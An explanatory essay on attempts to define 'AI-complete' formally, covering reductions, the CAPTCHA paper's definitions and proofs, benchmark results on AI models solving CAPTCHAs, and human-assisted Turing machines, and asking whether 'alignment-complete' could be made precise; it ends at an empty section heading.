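# Formal theories of AI-completeness and whether they could define alignment-completeness

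## What does it mean to call a problem complete, and where did "AI-complete" come from?

"AI-complete" is an informal label that computer scientists give a problem when they believe no machine could solve it without human-level intelligence. The classic examples are understanding ordinary language and seeing as well as a person does. The label dates from the 1980s and is modeled on "NP-complete", a term with an exact meaning in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since 2003, several authors have tried to give "AI-complete" an exact meaning, and some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to) now use "alignment-complete" in a similar way. How much either term means depends on how much of the theory behind NP-completeness applies to it.

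### Problems, oracles and reductions

In complexity theory, a problem is a set of inputs together with the correct answer to each. The simplest kind, a decision problem, has only yes and no for answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes it as a set in which one wants to decide membership, such as the prime numbers. For the input 91, the answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. In these terms, a single Sudoku puzzle is an input, and the problem is to decide whether any given partly filled grid has a legal completion. Theorists let the grids grow without limit because they measure how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Any fixed, finite collection of grids counts as easy by their standards, since a program could store the answers.

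An oracle is an imagined component that correctly answers every question of a given kind in a single step. Alan Turing introduced the idea in work published in 1939. An oracle doesn't have to be possible to build, and it may even answer questions that no computer program can. Because the definition doesn't specify how an oracle works, AI theorists could later put a human in its place.

A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem by using a solver for another. For example, a solver for colouring puzzles can be used to solve a small Sudoku. The Sudoku is a four-by-four grid in which each of the digits 1 to 4 must appear once in every row, column and two-by-two box. The colouring puzzle is a drawing of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to decide whether the dots can be coloured with four colours so that no two joined dots have the same colour.

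1. Draw a dot for each of the 16 cells, and join two dots whenever their cells share a row, a column or a box. This takes 56 lines.
2. Add four more dots, one for each digit, and join them all to one another. They must then take four different colours, and they serve as a key.
3. For each digit already printed in the grid, join that cell's dot to the three key dots that stand for the other digits.

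We then use the solver to check whether the drawing has a legal colouring. If the Sudoku has a completion, giving each dot the colour of its digit produces a legal colouring. Conversely, if a legal colouring exists, each cell's dot shares its colour with exactly one key dot, and filling each cell with that key dot's digit gives a legal completion. So for every grid, the drawing has a legal colouring exactly when the Sudoku has a completion. The same method extends to larger grids with more colours.

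This is a many-one reduction, which calls the solver once and returns its answer unchanged. It shows that colouring is at least as hard as Sudoku, but not that Sudoku is hard. People new to the subject often get this backwards. To prove that a new problem is hard, one has to take a problem already known to be hard and reduce it to the new one.

A Turing reduction allows many questions to the solver, each of which can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the solver answers only yes or no, and its owner wants the finished grid. If the grid has a completion, the owner can write a 1 in the first empty cell and ask whether the grid still has one, try 2 if the answer is no, and so on, then do the same for each remaining cell. With four digits printed there are 12 empty cells, and each needs at most three questions (if three digits fail, the fourth is right), so 36 questions are always enough. A Turing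 reduction also allows an answer to be reversed, turning "does a completion exist?" into "is there no completion?". A many-one reduction allows neither repeated questions nor reversed answers, so a proof that uses one establishes a tighter link between the two problems.

### Classes, hardness and completeness

A complexity class is a set of problems that share some limit on resources. The usual limit is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists treat this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". Four classes matter here:

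- P contains the decision problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is one.
- NP contains the decision problems in which every yes has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, as a finished grid proves that a Sudoku has a completion.
- coNP contains the decision problems in which every no has such a proof. "Does this grid have no completion?" is an example, because a finished grid refutes it.
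- PSPACE contains the decision problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes the three classes above, and also questions such as whether the player to move can force a win at Reversi, on boards of any size.

A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class when it is also a member. Hardness alone can tell us little, because only membership puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. For example, the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, is hard for NP. A Sudoku puzzle can be turned into a program that searches for a solution and stops only if it finds one, so deciding whether the program stops also decides whether the puzzle can be solved. But no program solves the halting problem in general, so it lies far outside NP. Any two complete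 problems for a class reduce to each other, because each is in the class and every problem in the class reduces to each of them.

The definition also needs to limit the reduction. If the procedure that turns Sudoku grids into drawings had unlimited time, it could solve the Sudoku and then output a trivial drawing with the matching answer. Almost any problem would then count as being as hard as any other. Similarly, under polynomial-time reductions, every problem in P is complete for P except two degenerate ones (always yes and always no), so the label is uninformative there. A definition of completeness in a new field therefore has to specify how much computation the reduction may use.

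Not every class has a complete problem. Michael Sipser showed in 1982 that the class of problems which coin-tossing programs can solve quickly, with a small chance of error, has no complete problem when the programs can consult a suitably chosen oracle. The AI theorists wanted something close to a class of problems for machines with fallible helpers, and one would have to prove that such a class has a complete problem.

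### What NP-completeness achieved

To show that a problem is hard for NP, one must reduce every problem in NP to it, including those nobody has thought of yet. Stephen Cook did this in 1971 for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published the same kind of result in 1973.

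The proof works because every problem in NP comes with a program that checks proposed proofs in polynomial time. A run of that program can be written as a table, with each row showing the contents of memory at one step. Each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above, so a short formula can state that the cell is correct. The full formula combines these short formulas with one that fixes the input in the top row and one that requires the verdict "valid" at the end. It leaves free the part of the top row that holds the proposed proof, so it can be satisfied exactly when some proof would pass the check. The construction uses only the checking program and the input, so it works the same way whatever the original problem was about.

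After that the work became much easier. Reductions chain together, so reducing satisfiability to a new problem shows that every problem in NP reduces to it too. In 1972 Richard Karp used this method to show that 21 problems were NP-complete, among them the colouring puzzle above, with the number of colours as part of the input. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, a 2012 paper that aims to do the same for AI, credits Karp with starting the field of computational complexity. That is a little generous, since the field was already several years old, but Karp's list did show that one problem proved complete could be used to prove many others complete.

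A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. No one has proved whether such a method exists, though complexity theorists generally believe that none does. NP-completeness also concerns the worst inputs as they grow, so particular cases can still be easy. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-complete, but a laptop can solve a newspaper's grid in a fraction of a second. Calling a problem "complete" in this sense describes how it relates to other problems, and doesn't by itself mean that it is too hard to solve.

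### How the label reached AI

The term "AI-complete" is usually credited to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, in the 1980s, but the written evidence is thin. Yampolskiy took the attribution from an online encyclopedia in January 2011. The citation that tends to accompany it is to Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a study written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of what AI could do for diplomats. Mallery's acknowledgments list Montalvo among about twenty people whose conversation informed the work, alongside Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. This places Montalvo among AI researchers around the time the term is said to have been coined, and a term coined in conversation might not leave much more written evidence than this.

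Mallery's study also helps explain why such a word was useful. The commercial success of the day was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a narrow subject. Building a moderately complex one took about two years. These programs failed abruptly when a task went beyond what the programmers had anticipated, a weakness researchers called brittleness. They had no common-sense reasoning to help them recover, and Mallery saw little hope of making them learn effectively, because they held only ready-made rules and no particular cases to learn from. Researchers kept meeting similar obstacles in vision, language and planning, so they had some reason to suspect a single underlying problem. They also used borrowed terminology loosely. Mallery writes of "exponential (NP-complete) algorithms", although completeness is a property of problems, not algorithms.

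In a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles, Erik Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem and explained that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. "One more" suggests that the term was already in circulation. In March 1991 Eric Raymond included it in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the creation of human-level intelligence, and which is "in other words, just too hard". It gives vision and natural language as examples because all attempts so far had foundered on the amount of context they seemed to require. The 1991 text gives the year in brackets after "so far", and later versions repeat the sentence with the year updated to 1993, 1996 and, in the current version, 2003. These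 updates show that the claim described the state of research at the time and was not a proven result.

Mueller and Raymond also meant slightly different things. For Mueller, a solver for one problem gives you solvers for the rest, which is close to how a reduction works. Taken literally, though, this makes every problem in AI complete, even the easy ones. Raymond's "presupposes" is about the order in which people achieve things. Suppose that only a team that already had human-level AI could build a perfect translator. Translation would then presuppose strong AI, but the finished translator might be no help as a component in a system for proving theorems or planning a journey.

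Stuart Shapiro came closest to a list like Karp's in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, where he named four areas as AI-complete, for reasons that Yampolskiy quotes. Natural language qualifies because understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. Problem solving qualifies because every area of AI consists of problems to solve. Knowledge representation and reasoning, which count as one area, are together supposed to be necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Vision qualifies if one takes "interpreting" an image "broadly enough".

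These arguments differ in kind from Karp's. The one about language goes from "this task needs a great deal of knowledge" to "a system that does this task can do everything" without giving the reduction that this step requires. Such a reduction would be a procedure that turns some other task into a question for the language system, then turns the reply into a solution. The argument about problem solving is true by definition. The argument about vision depends on how broadly one defines "interpreting".

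AI researchers, then, took from NP-completeness the idea of a group of problems where solving one would solve them all, but not the definitions that made it provable. "The Vision Problem" had no stated set of inputs with a correct answer to each. No one had defined the class for which it was supposed to be complete, so there was no common format like the one Cook's proof relied on. Nor had anyone said what could count as a reduction between two such problems, or how much work the reduction could do. Without these definitions, no one could show that a problem was not AI-complete, and the label spread freely. Yampolskiy's list of problems that someone has proposed as AI-complete includes foreign policy, dreaming, ubiquitous computing and managing changes to biomedical vocabularies.

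By contrast, *Human Language Comprehension is NP-Complete* applies the formal definition of completeness to one small part of language. The problem is to determine what each pronoun in an utterance refers to, such as recognising that "her" means Jocasta in "Jocasta loved her son". The paper proves that two models of this task are NP-hard and argues that the task stays within NP even when speakers leave words out. It therefore addresses both parts of completeness, hardness and membership, for a defined problem and a defined class. The result is much more modest than Shapiro's claim, because it makes the pronoun task as hard as colouring puzzles and Sudoku grids of unlimited size, which a program could solve without being able to hold a conversation.

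The looseness of the informal definition has since become a problem because large language models translate fluently, and machine translation was long a standard example of an AI-complete task. Their success could mean that translation was never AI-complete, or that systems which translate this well are most of the way to human-level intelligence. The informal definition doesn't tell us which. Formal definitions have been attempted, but Alex_Altair and Costanza R note in *AI-Complete*, an entry in the reference wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment research), that people still mostly use the term as a qualitative description of a problem's difficulty.

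### The same claim about alignment

Fully aligning an AI system would mean getting it to act on human values in everything it does. A minimal alignment target is much narrower, such as getting the system to stop when told to or to avoid harmful side effects while doing its job. Someone who calls such a target "alignment-complete" claims that achieving it would provide the means to achieve full alignment, and that it is therefore just as hard.

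Someone who works on a minimal target, hoping to get safety without first solving human values, needs this claim to be false for that target. An easy informal argument for the claim is that a system must know what people care about to know which side effects are harmful, so avoiding harmful side effects requires the whole of human values. This argument, which has the same form as Shapiro's about language, makes it plausible that the task needs *some* knowledge of values. It doesn't establish how much, or whether one could get the rest out of a system that had only learned to avoid side effects.

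A precise version would have to supply the missing step, a procedure that takes any solution to the minimal target and uses it to answer questions about what people value. As with the Sudoku, the direction matters. If a fully aligned system would also stop when told, that shows only that stopping is no harder than full alignment, which the hopeful researcher already believed. The amount of work the procedure takes matters just as much. If it takes little, the minimal target offers no shortcut, though any success with it would also bring full alignment within reach. If the conversion would instead take another twenty years of research into human values, the minimal target really was the easier problem, and it made sense to work on it first.

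## How did the CAPTCHA paper make "hard for AI" precise?

The earliest exact definition of a hard AI problem came from cryptographers who were trying to keep programs off websites. In September 2000, Yahoo's chief scientist told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that programs were invading the company's chat rooms and opening free email accounts by the hundred to send spam (Robinson, 2002, *Up to the Challenge*). Yahoo needed a puzzle that a computer could set and mark but not solve.

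Moni Naor had already proposed the idea in 1996, in *Verification of a human in the loop*. Naor suggested that before answering a request, a website could ask the user to solve a problem that people find easy and that the best known programs often get wrong. According to the list of requirements in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012), Naor also wanted programs to keep failing even after their programmers had learned exactly how the puzzles were made. But Naor's manuscript contained no specific test or formal definition.

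A CAPTCHA is a "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) made "hard for AI" precise by using the standard method in cryptography. No one can prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so cryptographers assume it, then prove that anyone who breaks a certain code could also factor large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues likewise assume that a precisely stated AI problem is hard, then prove that any program that passes their test could be used to solve it. They saw no way to avoid the assumption, because people pass the test, and if the human brain counts as a program, a program that passes already exists.

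### The definitions

An **AI problem** is a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution that fixes how often each instance comes up, and f gives the correct answer to each. Some nonzero fraction of people, however small, must also be able to answer instances drawn from D with a success rate above a stated level. For example, S could be all distorted images of words from a certain list, D the output of the program that draws them, and f the word in each image. The definition lets people take as long as they need, "even if we have to assume they will live hundreds of years".

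A **(δ, τ) solution** is a program that takes at most τ steps on any instance and answers correctly with probability at least δ on instances drawn from D. For example, a program that reads 80% of the distorted words in at most a billion steps each is a (0.8, one billion) solution.

A problem is **(δ, τ)-hard** if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

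An **(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA** is a test with two properties. First, at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, which only an experiment can establish. Second, there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem and a procedure that turns any program passing the test with probability greater than η into a (δ, τ) solution of that problem.

The second property is a reduction to the test from a problem assumed to be hard, which is the direction needed to prove the test hard. In general it is a Turing reduction, since the procedure can query the program that passes the test as often as the time limit allows. Unlike an oracle, this program can be wrong, so a proof has to track how its errors add up.

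The "public" in the name is also part of the definition. An attacker may know everything about the test except its random choices. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a test that shows a paragraph from either a long secret book or a text generator and asks whether it makes sense. The test might well keep programs out, but it isn't a CAPTCHA, because an attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

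### PIX, MATCHA and the proof

PIX, one of two families of tests the paper describes, shows a distorted picture and a list of labels, and the player has to choose the right label in time. One version used twenty animals, and Yahoo's distorted-word test was PIX with words as labels. The reduction is immediate because each round of the test is an instance of the underlying problem, so a program that passes with probability δ solves the problem with probability δ. This many-one reduction has no loss in success probability, but it proves very little because the test and the hard problem are the same.

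MATCHA needs a real proof. It uses a public collection of n pictures and a set of distortions, and the underlying problem is to identify which of the n pictures a distorted image came from. People would take a long time to search a large collection, so the test asks an easier question:

1. The test flips a coin. On heads, it shows a picture beside a distorted copy of the same picture. On tails, it distorts one picture and shows it beside a different one, picked uniformly from the rest.
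2. The player answers "same" or "different" within the time limit.
3. A wrong answer fails the test. A correct "same" passes it. A correct "different" starts a new round.

A program that always answers "same" passes half the time, while one that always answers "different" keeps playing until a matching pair comes up and then fails. The extra rounds are needed for the proof. Someone who uses a program that passes the test to search the collection will mostly show it pairs that don't match, so the test has to penalize false matches heavily.

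Von Ahn and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that if a program passes MATCHA with probability at least η, it can be used to identify the original picture with probability at least

η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

Suppose a program passes with probability σ. We can use it to identify a distorted image by showing it the image beside each of the n pictures in turn, then choosing at random from the pictures for which it answers "same". This takes n questions. The program misses a true match with probability p₀ and reports a false match with probability p₁.

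The first step is to relate these error rates to σ. The program fails a game if it misses a match on heads, reports a false match on tails, or correctly answers "different" on tails and then fails in a later round. So

1 − σ = ½p₀ + ½[p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − σ)],

which rearranges to σ = (1 − p₀) / (1 + p₁). It follows that 1 − p₀ is at least σ and that p₁ is at most 2(1 − σ).

The pile contains the original with probability 1 − p₀ and, on average, (n − 1)p₁ wrong pictures. If the pile has s pictures, including the original, a random choice from it is right with probability 1/s. The average of 1/s is at least 1 divided by the average of s, so the search succeeds with probability at least (1 − p₀) / (1 + np₁). Substituting the two inequalities from the first step gives the lemma.

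The printed proof has two flaws, but the result holds despite both. First, the proof justifies the step about averages by calling the function 1/x concave. The function is actually convex, and the inequality the proof needs holds for convex functions. Second, the proof assumes that the size of the pile is independent of whether the original is in it. This assumption can fail. If a program answers "same" to every pairing for half of the distorted images and "different" to every pairing for the other half, the pile contains all the other pictures whenever it contains the original.

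To close the gap, we count only the cases in which the original is in the pile. The expected number of wrong pictures beside it can then be as high as (n − 1)p₁ / (1 − p₀). If σ is above one half, so is 1 − p₀, and this number is less than 2np₁. The search then succeeds with probability at least (1 − p₀) / (1 + 2np₁). Since 1 − p₀ equals σ(1 + p₁), and p₁ is at most (1 + p₁)(1 − σ), this bound is still at least σ / (1 + 2n(1 − σ)). If σ is one half or less, the lemma's bound is lower than the success probability of a random guess among the n pictures, so this case needs no further proof.

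With 1,000 pictures, the guarantee looks like this:

| Success on MATCHA (η) | Guaranteed success at identifying the picture |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | 0.83 |

Most of this loss is real and not a weakness of the proof. A program that never misses a true match and reports a false one 1% of the time, independently for each pair, passes MATCHA 99% of the time. In a search through 1,000 pictures, it will report about ten false matches along with the original, so a random choice among the matches is right only about a tenth of the time.

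### The threshold, and repeating the test

To call MATCHA a CAPTCHA, one has to state a threshold η such that any program passing with probability above η can be turned into one that solves the hard problem. In Theorem 1, von Ahn and colleagues print this threshold as (2 − n)δ / (2δ − n), which doesn't follow from the lemma and can't be right. With 1,000 pictures and δ = 0.5, it comes to 0.4995. A program that always answers "same" passes with probability 0.5, so the theorem would turn it into a program that identifies half of all distorted pictures. But the search would put all 1,000 pictures in the pile and be right once in a thousand tries.

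The correct threshold comes from setting the lemma's bound equal to δ and solving for η:

η = δ(1 + 2n) / (1 + 2nδ).

For the same numbers this is 0.9995. The printed formula always gives a value slightly below δ, which would make MATCHA about as good a test as PIX. With the corrected formula, the proof covers only programs that fail fewer than one game in 2,000, and most people probably fail more often than that. The definition of a CAPTCHA doesn't require people to do better than η, but a test is useless for telling people from programs unless people do.

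A designer can lower the threshold by making a stronger assumption. If AI researchers agree that programs can't identify even 1% of the pictures, then δ is 0.01 and the threshold falls to about 0.953, which an attentive person can exceed.

Repetition can then widen the gap between people and programs. If the best program passes a test with probability 0.10, requiring two passes in a row cuts that to 0.01, but someone who passes 90% of the time then succeeds only 81% of the time. Allowing some failures works better. If the test requires at least three passes out of five, the same person succeeds about 99% of the time and the program less than 1%. Von Ahn and colleagues show that this kind of repetition can widen any positive gap until people nearly always pass and programs nearly always fail. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap can quadruple the rounds.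 For MATCHA, with the threshold at 0.953 and people at 0.99, it would take something like a hundred games to tell people from programs with any confidence. Von Ahn and colleagues call MATCHA "somewhat impractical".

Repeating a CAPTCHA serves the same purpose as lengthening a key in cryptography. When computers get better at factoring 1,024-bit numbers, cryptographers can move to 2,048 bits. An AI problem as defined here has no size to increase, so designers ask for more rounds instead, which works only while people still do better than computers on each round.

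### What kind of hardness this is

This is a large improvement on the informal talk of AI-completeness in the 1990s. The problem has stated inputs and answers, the reduction is an explicit procedure, and the bounds are numbers that anyone can check. Checking them shows that Theorem 1 is wrong. The definition also measures difficulty on typical instances, which suits security better than NP-completeness does, because a puzzle that is hard only in rare cases would let most programs through.

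But the paper defines no class of problems, so it has no complete problem. Each CAPTCHA comes with its own hard problem. A program that passes MATCHA with one set of pictures and distortions gives a solution for that set, and the lemma implies nothing about other pictures, let alone language or planning. Nobody reduced all AI problems to picture matching, the way Cook had reduced all of NP to satisfiability, and the paper didn't aim to. It warns readers not to inspect its definition of an AI problem "with a philosophical eye", since the definition only has to cover some problems that researchers agree are hard.

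NP-hardness is a mathematical fact about a problem, whereas a (δ, τ)-hard problem can stop being hard when someone writes a better program. Yampolskiy, who quotes these definitions in building a theory of AI-completeness, describes the criterion as "democratic consensus" among researchers. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that cryptography depends on similar agreements about factoring. They concede that assuming an AI problem is hard is more questionable than assuming that P and NP differ, because many AI researchers expect all such problems to be solved eventually. But they think it may be more reasonable than assuming the hardness of factoring, which a quantum computer could undermine.

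The definition ties hardness to current programs because a statement that *no* program exists would usually be false. A program could store all the answers, as it could for a fixed collection of Sudoku grids. Security depends on whether anybody has such a program. Still, the AI community's agreement is an odd thing to include in a definition, since it's unclear who counts as part of that community or how one would find out what it agrees on. "CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" noted that nobody had yet published exact versions of its picture problems as challenges, so researchers had had no chance to form a view on most of them.

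The definition needs a measured gap in performance between two kinds of solver, and either kind can be the one that does better. For example, *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a timed test that AI agents can pass and people can't, for services that want to admit only agents.

### How the assumption fared

The first assumption failed before the paper was in print. Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word against a cluttered background. Von Ahn and colleagues report in their closing remarks that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, of the University of California, Berkeley, had written a program that passed it with probability about 0.8. Mori and Malik's published paper, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, reports a 92% success rate. Their program also passed 33% of the time on Gimpy, a harder test that requires naming three words from an overlapping jumble. That rate was enough to defeat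 the test because a program can try thousands of times.

An earlier attack shows why the distribution D belongs in the definition. Henry Baird and Monica Chew adapted a commercial-style text reader to solve about 20% of Gimpy puzzles. Robinson noted that because their program was deterministic and always solved the same puzzles, Yahoo could restore the test by leaving those puzzles out. Doing so would change D, but the task would still be to read a distorted word. Mori and Malik's program made random choices and could solve different puzzles on each attempt, so there was no fixed set to remove.

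*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed as an arms race in which designers moved from distorted text to recognising objects in photographs, and then to small logic puzzles. Each type lasted until machines could solve it. General-purpose AI models have sped up this cycle. In tests reported in *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved between 77% and 90% of the simplest text puzzles, depending on how it was prompted, but only 40% to 50% of Google's reCAPTCHA picture puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that the best agents still did far worse than people on interactive puzzles.

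That changed within a year. By December 2025, *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models could reliably solve recognition puzzles about as fast and as cheaply as people. Liu and colleagues then found that leading models solved between 80% and 100% of existing logic puzzles. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% overall. Four of the eight solved every text puzzle, so on text there is no longer a gap between people and models that repeating the test could widen.

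AI models still do worse than people on some CAPTCHAs. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62%. Song and colleagues also ran a version that checked *how* the agent reached its answer, for example whether it had dragged a puzzle piece in a plausible way, and the best score dropped to 45%. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 types of interactive puzzle. People scored 94.1%, three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and a small open model trained for the purpose scored 71.7%. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an account of a Claude model, so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it, that went back and forth over which shape was the odd one out until the puzzle expired.

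Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, on which people scored 98.8% and the best agent 5.9%. They selected for this gap by keeping a type only if people solved more than 90% of a trial batch and one strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved less than 30%. Like the 2003 CAPTCHA paper, they looked for problems that current programs can't solve, but they used an experiment in place of the AI community's opinion. They offer no reduction, so a program could beat these puzzles without solving any other problem.

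The 2003 paper's answer to all this was to switch to another problem once programs solve the current one. A website needs its test to hold only for the minute or so that a visitor spends on it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. That argument is still sound, but switching now protects a website for less time. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reproduces the summary of a study in which a solver that learns from use scored 85.4% across 16 kinds of puzzle. In a simulated year-long contest, the defender altered the images every month to defeat the solver, which recovered each time.

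### Did anyone win?

Von Ahn and colleagues promised a "win-win situation". Either a CAPTCHA stays unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They proved one version of the second case, where the useful problem is exchanging secret messages hidden in ordinary pictures while a censor distorts every picture on the way. If the receiver has a program that labels distorted pictures correctly with probability δ, each picture can carry a hidden bit that the receiver reads correctly with probability ½ + δ(1 − c)/4, where c is the chance that two random pictures share a label. If the labels are twenty equally common animals and δ = 0.8, this probability is 0.69. If the sender repeats each bit in many pictures and the receiver takes the majority, they can make errors as rare as they like.

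The first break fits the promise fairly well. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik used a general method for comparing shapes, and they report applying the same ideas to handwritten digits, three-dimensional objects and finding people in images. Blum told Robinson that he was "impressed . . . and grateful". But the program also exploited EZ-Gimpy's public list of 561 words by discarding any reading that wasn't on it. It solved the problem as stated, with that list and those distortions, which is less than learning to read distorted text. Robinson raises a similar concern about PIX, that a particular version can be much easier than the AI problem behind it because its pictures must be public.

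The corrected threshold reveals a further problem for MATCHA, because neither half of the promise holds for a wide range of programs. With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes 99% of games does about as well as a person, so the test no longer protects the website. Yet the lemma guarantees only that the program can identify one picture in twenty, which may be of very little use to vision research.

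The recent breaks were mostly a result of enormous progress in AI, rather than a cause of it. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were built for general use, and they could solve CAPTCHAs because they had become good at interpreting images and instructions. CAPTCHAs may have given vision researchers some useful early test cases, but it's hard to argue that they drove the advances that led to the breaks.

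An attacker can also get past any CAPTCHA cheaply by having a program fill in the forms and forward each puzzle to a person who is paid to solve it. This makes the test useless without solving any AI problem. The promise doesn't cover this case because the 2003 definitions apply only to programs that work without human help.

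## What does a Turing machine with human help measure?

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) makes human help part of the computation, unlike the CAPTCHA definitions. Its human-assisted Turing machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can query a human oracle. The paper classifies problems by how much work the human and the machine each have to do.

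They hoped this would help websites tell people from programs and let researchers measure progress across AI without a separate score for every problem. According to the University of Illinois research profile *Eyal Amir*, Amir thought researchers were missing the underlying computational issue when they split these problems up and solved the pieces in isolation.

### Four versions of the human

Yampolskiy, whose theory builds on this one, restates four versions of the oracle. In each, the human can solve some collection of decision problems L₁, L₂ and so on.

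- In the simplest, the human answers any question about any of these problems correctly, in constant time.
- In another, each problem Lᵢ has its own time function fᵢ, and an answer about an input of length n takes fᵢ(n) steps.
- A probabilistic version gives each problem a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the human's answer is correct.
- A version with rewards gives each problem a utility function uᵢ, because people do better on tasks that pay.

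The version with rewards is the least developed. As Yampolskiy presents it, the definition attaches a utility function to each problem but has no rule for how much an extra dollar improves a person's speed or accuracy.

These definitions don't limit the collection to problems people can solve. It could include the halting problem, and the mathematics would still work. Whoever applies the model has to decide what a human can do, and the results depend on that decision.

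### Two costs for every method

The cost of a method is a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the human's work and Φ_M is the machine's. Both usually appear in "big O" notation, which gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. O(1) means that the work stays below a fixed limit however large the input is, O(n) that it grows at most in proportion to the input, and poly(n) that it grows no faster than some power of n. A 2009 copy of Wikipedia's article on AI-completeness lists the results:

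| Task | Human work | Machine work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | O(1) | poly(n) |
| Turing test, human remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
| Turing test, machine resends the conversation each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| The same, counting the human's reading time | O(n²) | O(n²) |
| ESP game | O(n) | O(n) |
| Labelling images | O(n) | O(n) |
| Classifying images, human only | O(n) | O(n) |
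| Classifying images, relying less on the human | O(log n) | O(n log n) |

For printed text, a fixed number of human answers is enough for a document of any length. The human can name each letter shape once, and the machine can then match every later copy. If all documents used the same font, someone could name the letters in advance and the program wouldn't need a human.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. A human-assisted machine can pass by forwarding the judge's messages to the human and sending back the replies. If the human remembers the conversation, the machine forwards each sentence once. If the human is modeled as an ordinary oracle, which has no memory, the machine must resend the whole conversation so far with each new sentence. For a conversation of 100 sentences, it sends 1 + 2 + …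 + 100 = 5,050 sentences, and for n sentences it sends about n²/2. The human still gives at most n answers, but if reading takes time, the human's work also grows with the square of n.

All three figures are for the same conversation and differ only because we assume different things about the human's memory and reading speed. None of them measures how hard it is to converse like a person.

Shahaf and Amir also define reductions between problems. Yampolskiy describes a reduction from understanding written language to understanding speech, in which text-to-speech software reads the sentence aloud and a speech solver interprets it. This shows that understanding speech is at least as hard as understanding text, provided the conversion loses no information. Some can be lost, since a question about a yacht club's "sail" sounds the same as one about its "sale". The software could fix this by spelling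 out ambiguous words, but a complete reduction would have to include that step.

Reductions between problems of this kind must also limit human help. If the procedure that converts the question can consult the human freely, it can get the answer from the human and ignore the solver. Nearly every problem people can solve would then reduce to every other, much as unlimited computing time makes ordinary reductions worthless. The text-to-speech reduction avoids this difficulty because it uses no human answers.

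### Sorting a million items with twenty answers

The more efficient way to classify images in the table depends on asking the human the right questions. Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, illustrate this with an example they credit to Shahaf and Amir. There are n items, each with a known number x. The correct label is 1 if x is above some threshold w and 0 otherwise. The machine doesn't know w, but a human can label any item correctly.

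If the human labels everything, a million items take a million answers, or about 35 weeks of full-time work at five seconds each. The machine can instead sort the items by x, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and ask about the one in the middle. If the human answers 1, every item above it is also a 1, and if the human answers 0, every item below it is also a 0. Either answer settles half the items, and the machine repeats the process with the rest. This binary search needs about 20 answers, or less than two minutes of the human's time.

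The number of questions for the human can't go any lower, because the boundary could fall in any of 1,000,001 places and 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 524,288. But the machine can do less work, because it doesn't need to sort the list. A standard algorithm finds the middle value of an unsorted list in time proportional to the list's length. The machine can use it to find the middle item, ask the human about that item, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. The lists have lengths n, n/2, n/4 and so on, which add up to less than 2n, so the complexity is ⟨O(log n), O(n)⟩. This improves on the ⟨O(log n), O(n log n)⟩ in the table, which was only the complexity of one method.

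The saving is possible only because we know in advance that the labels follow a threshold on a known number. If the task were to pick out funny photographs, we would have no such number to sort by, and the human might have to look at every photograph.

### The Human Oracle Model

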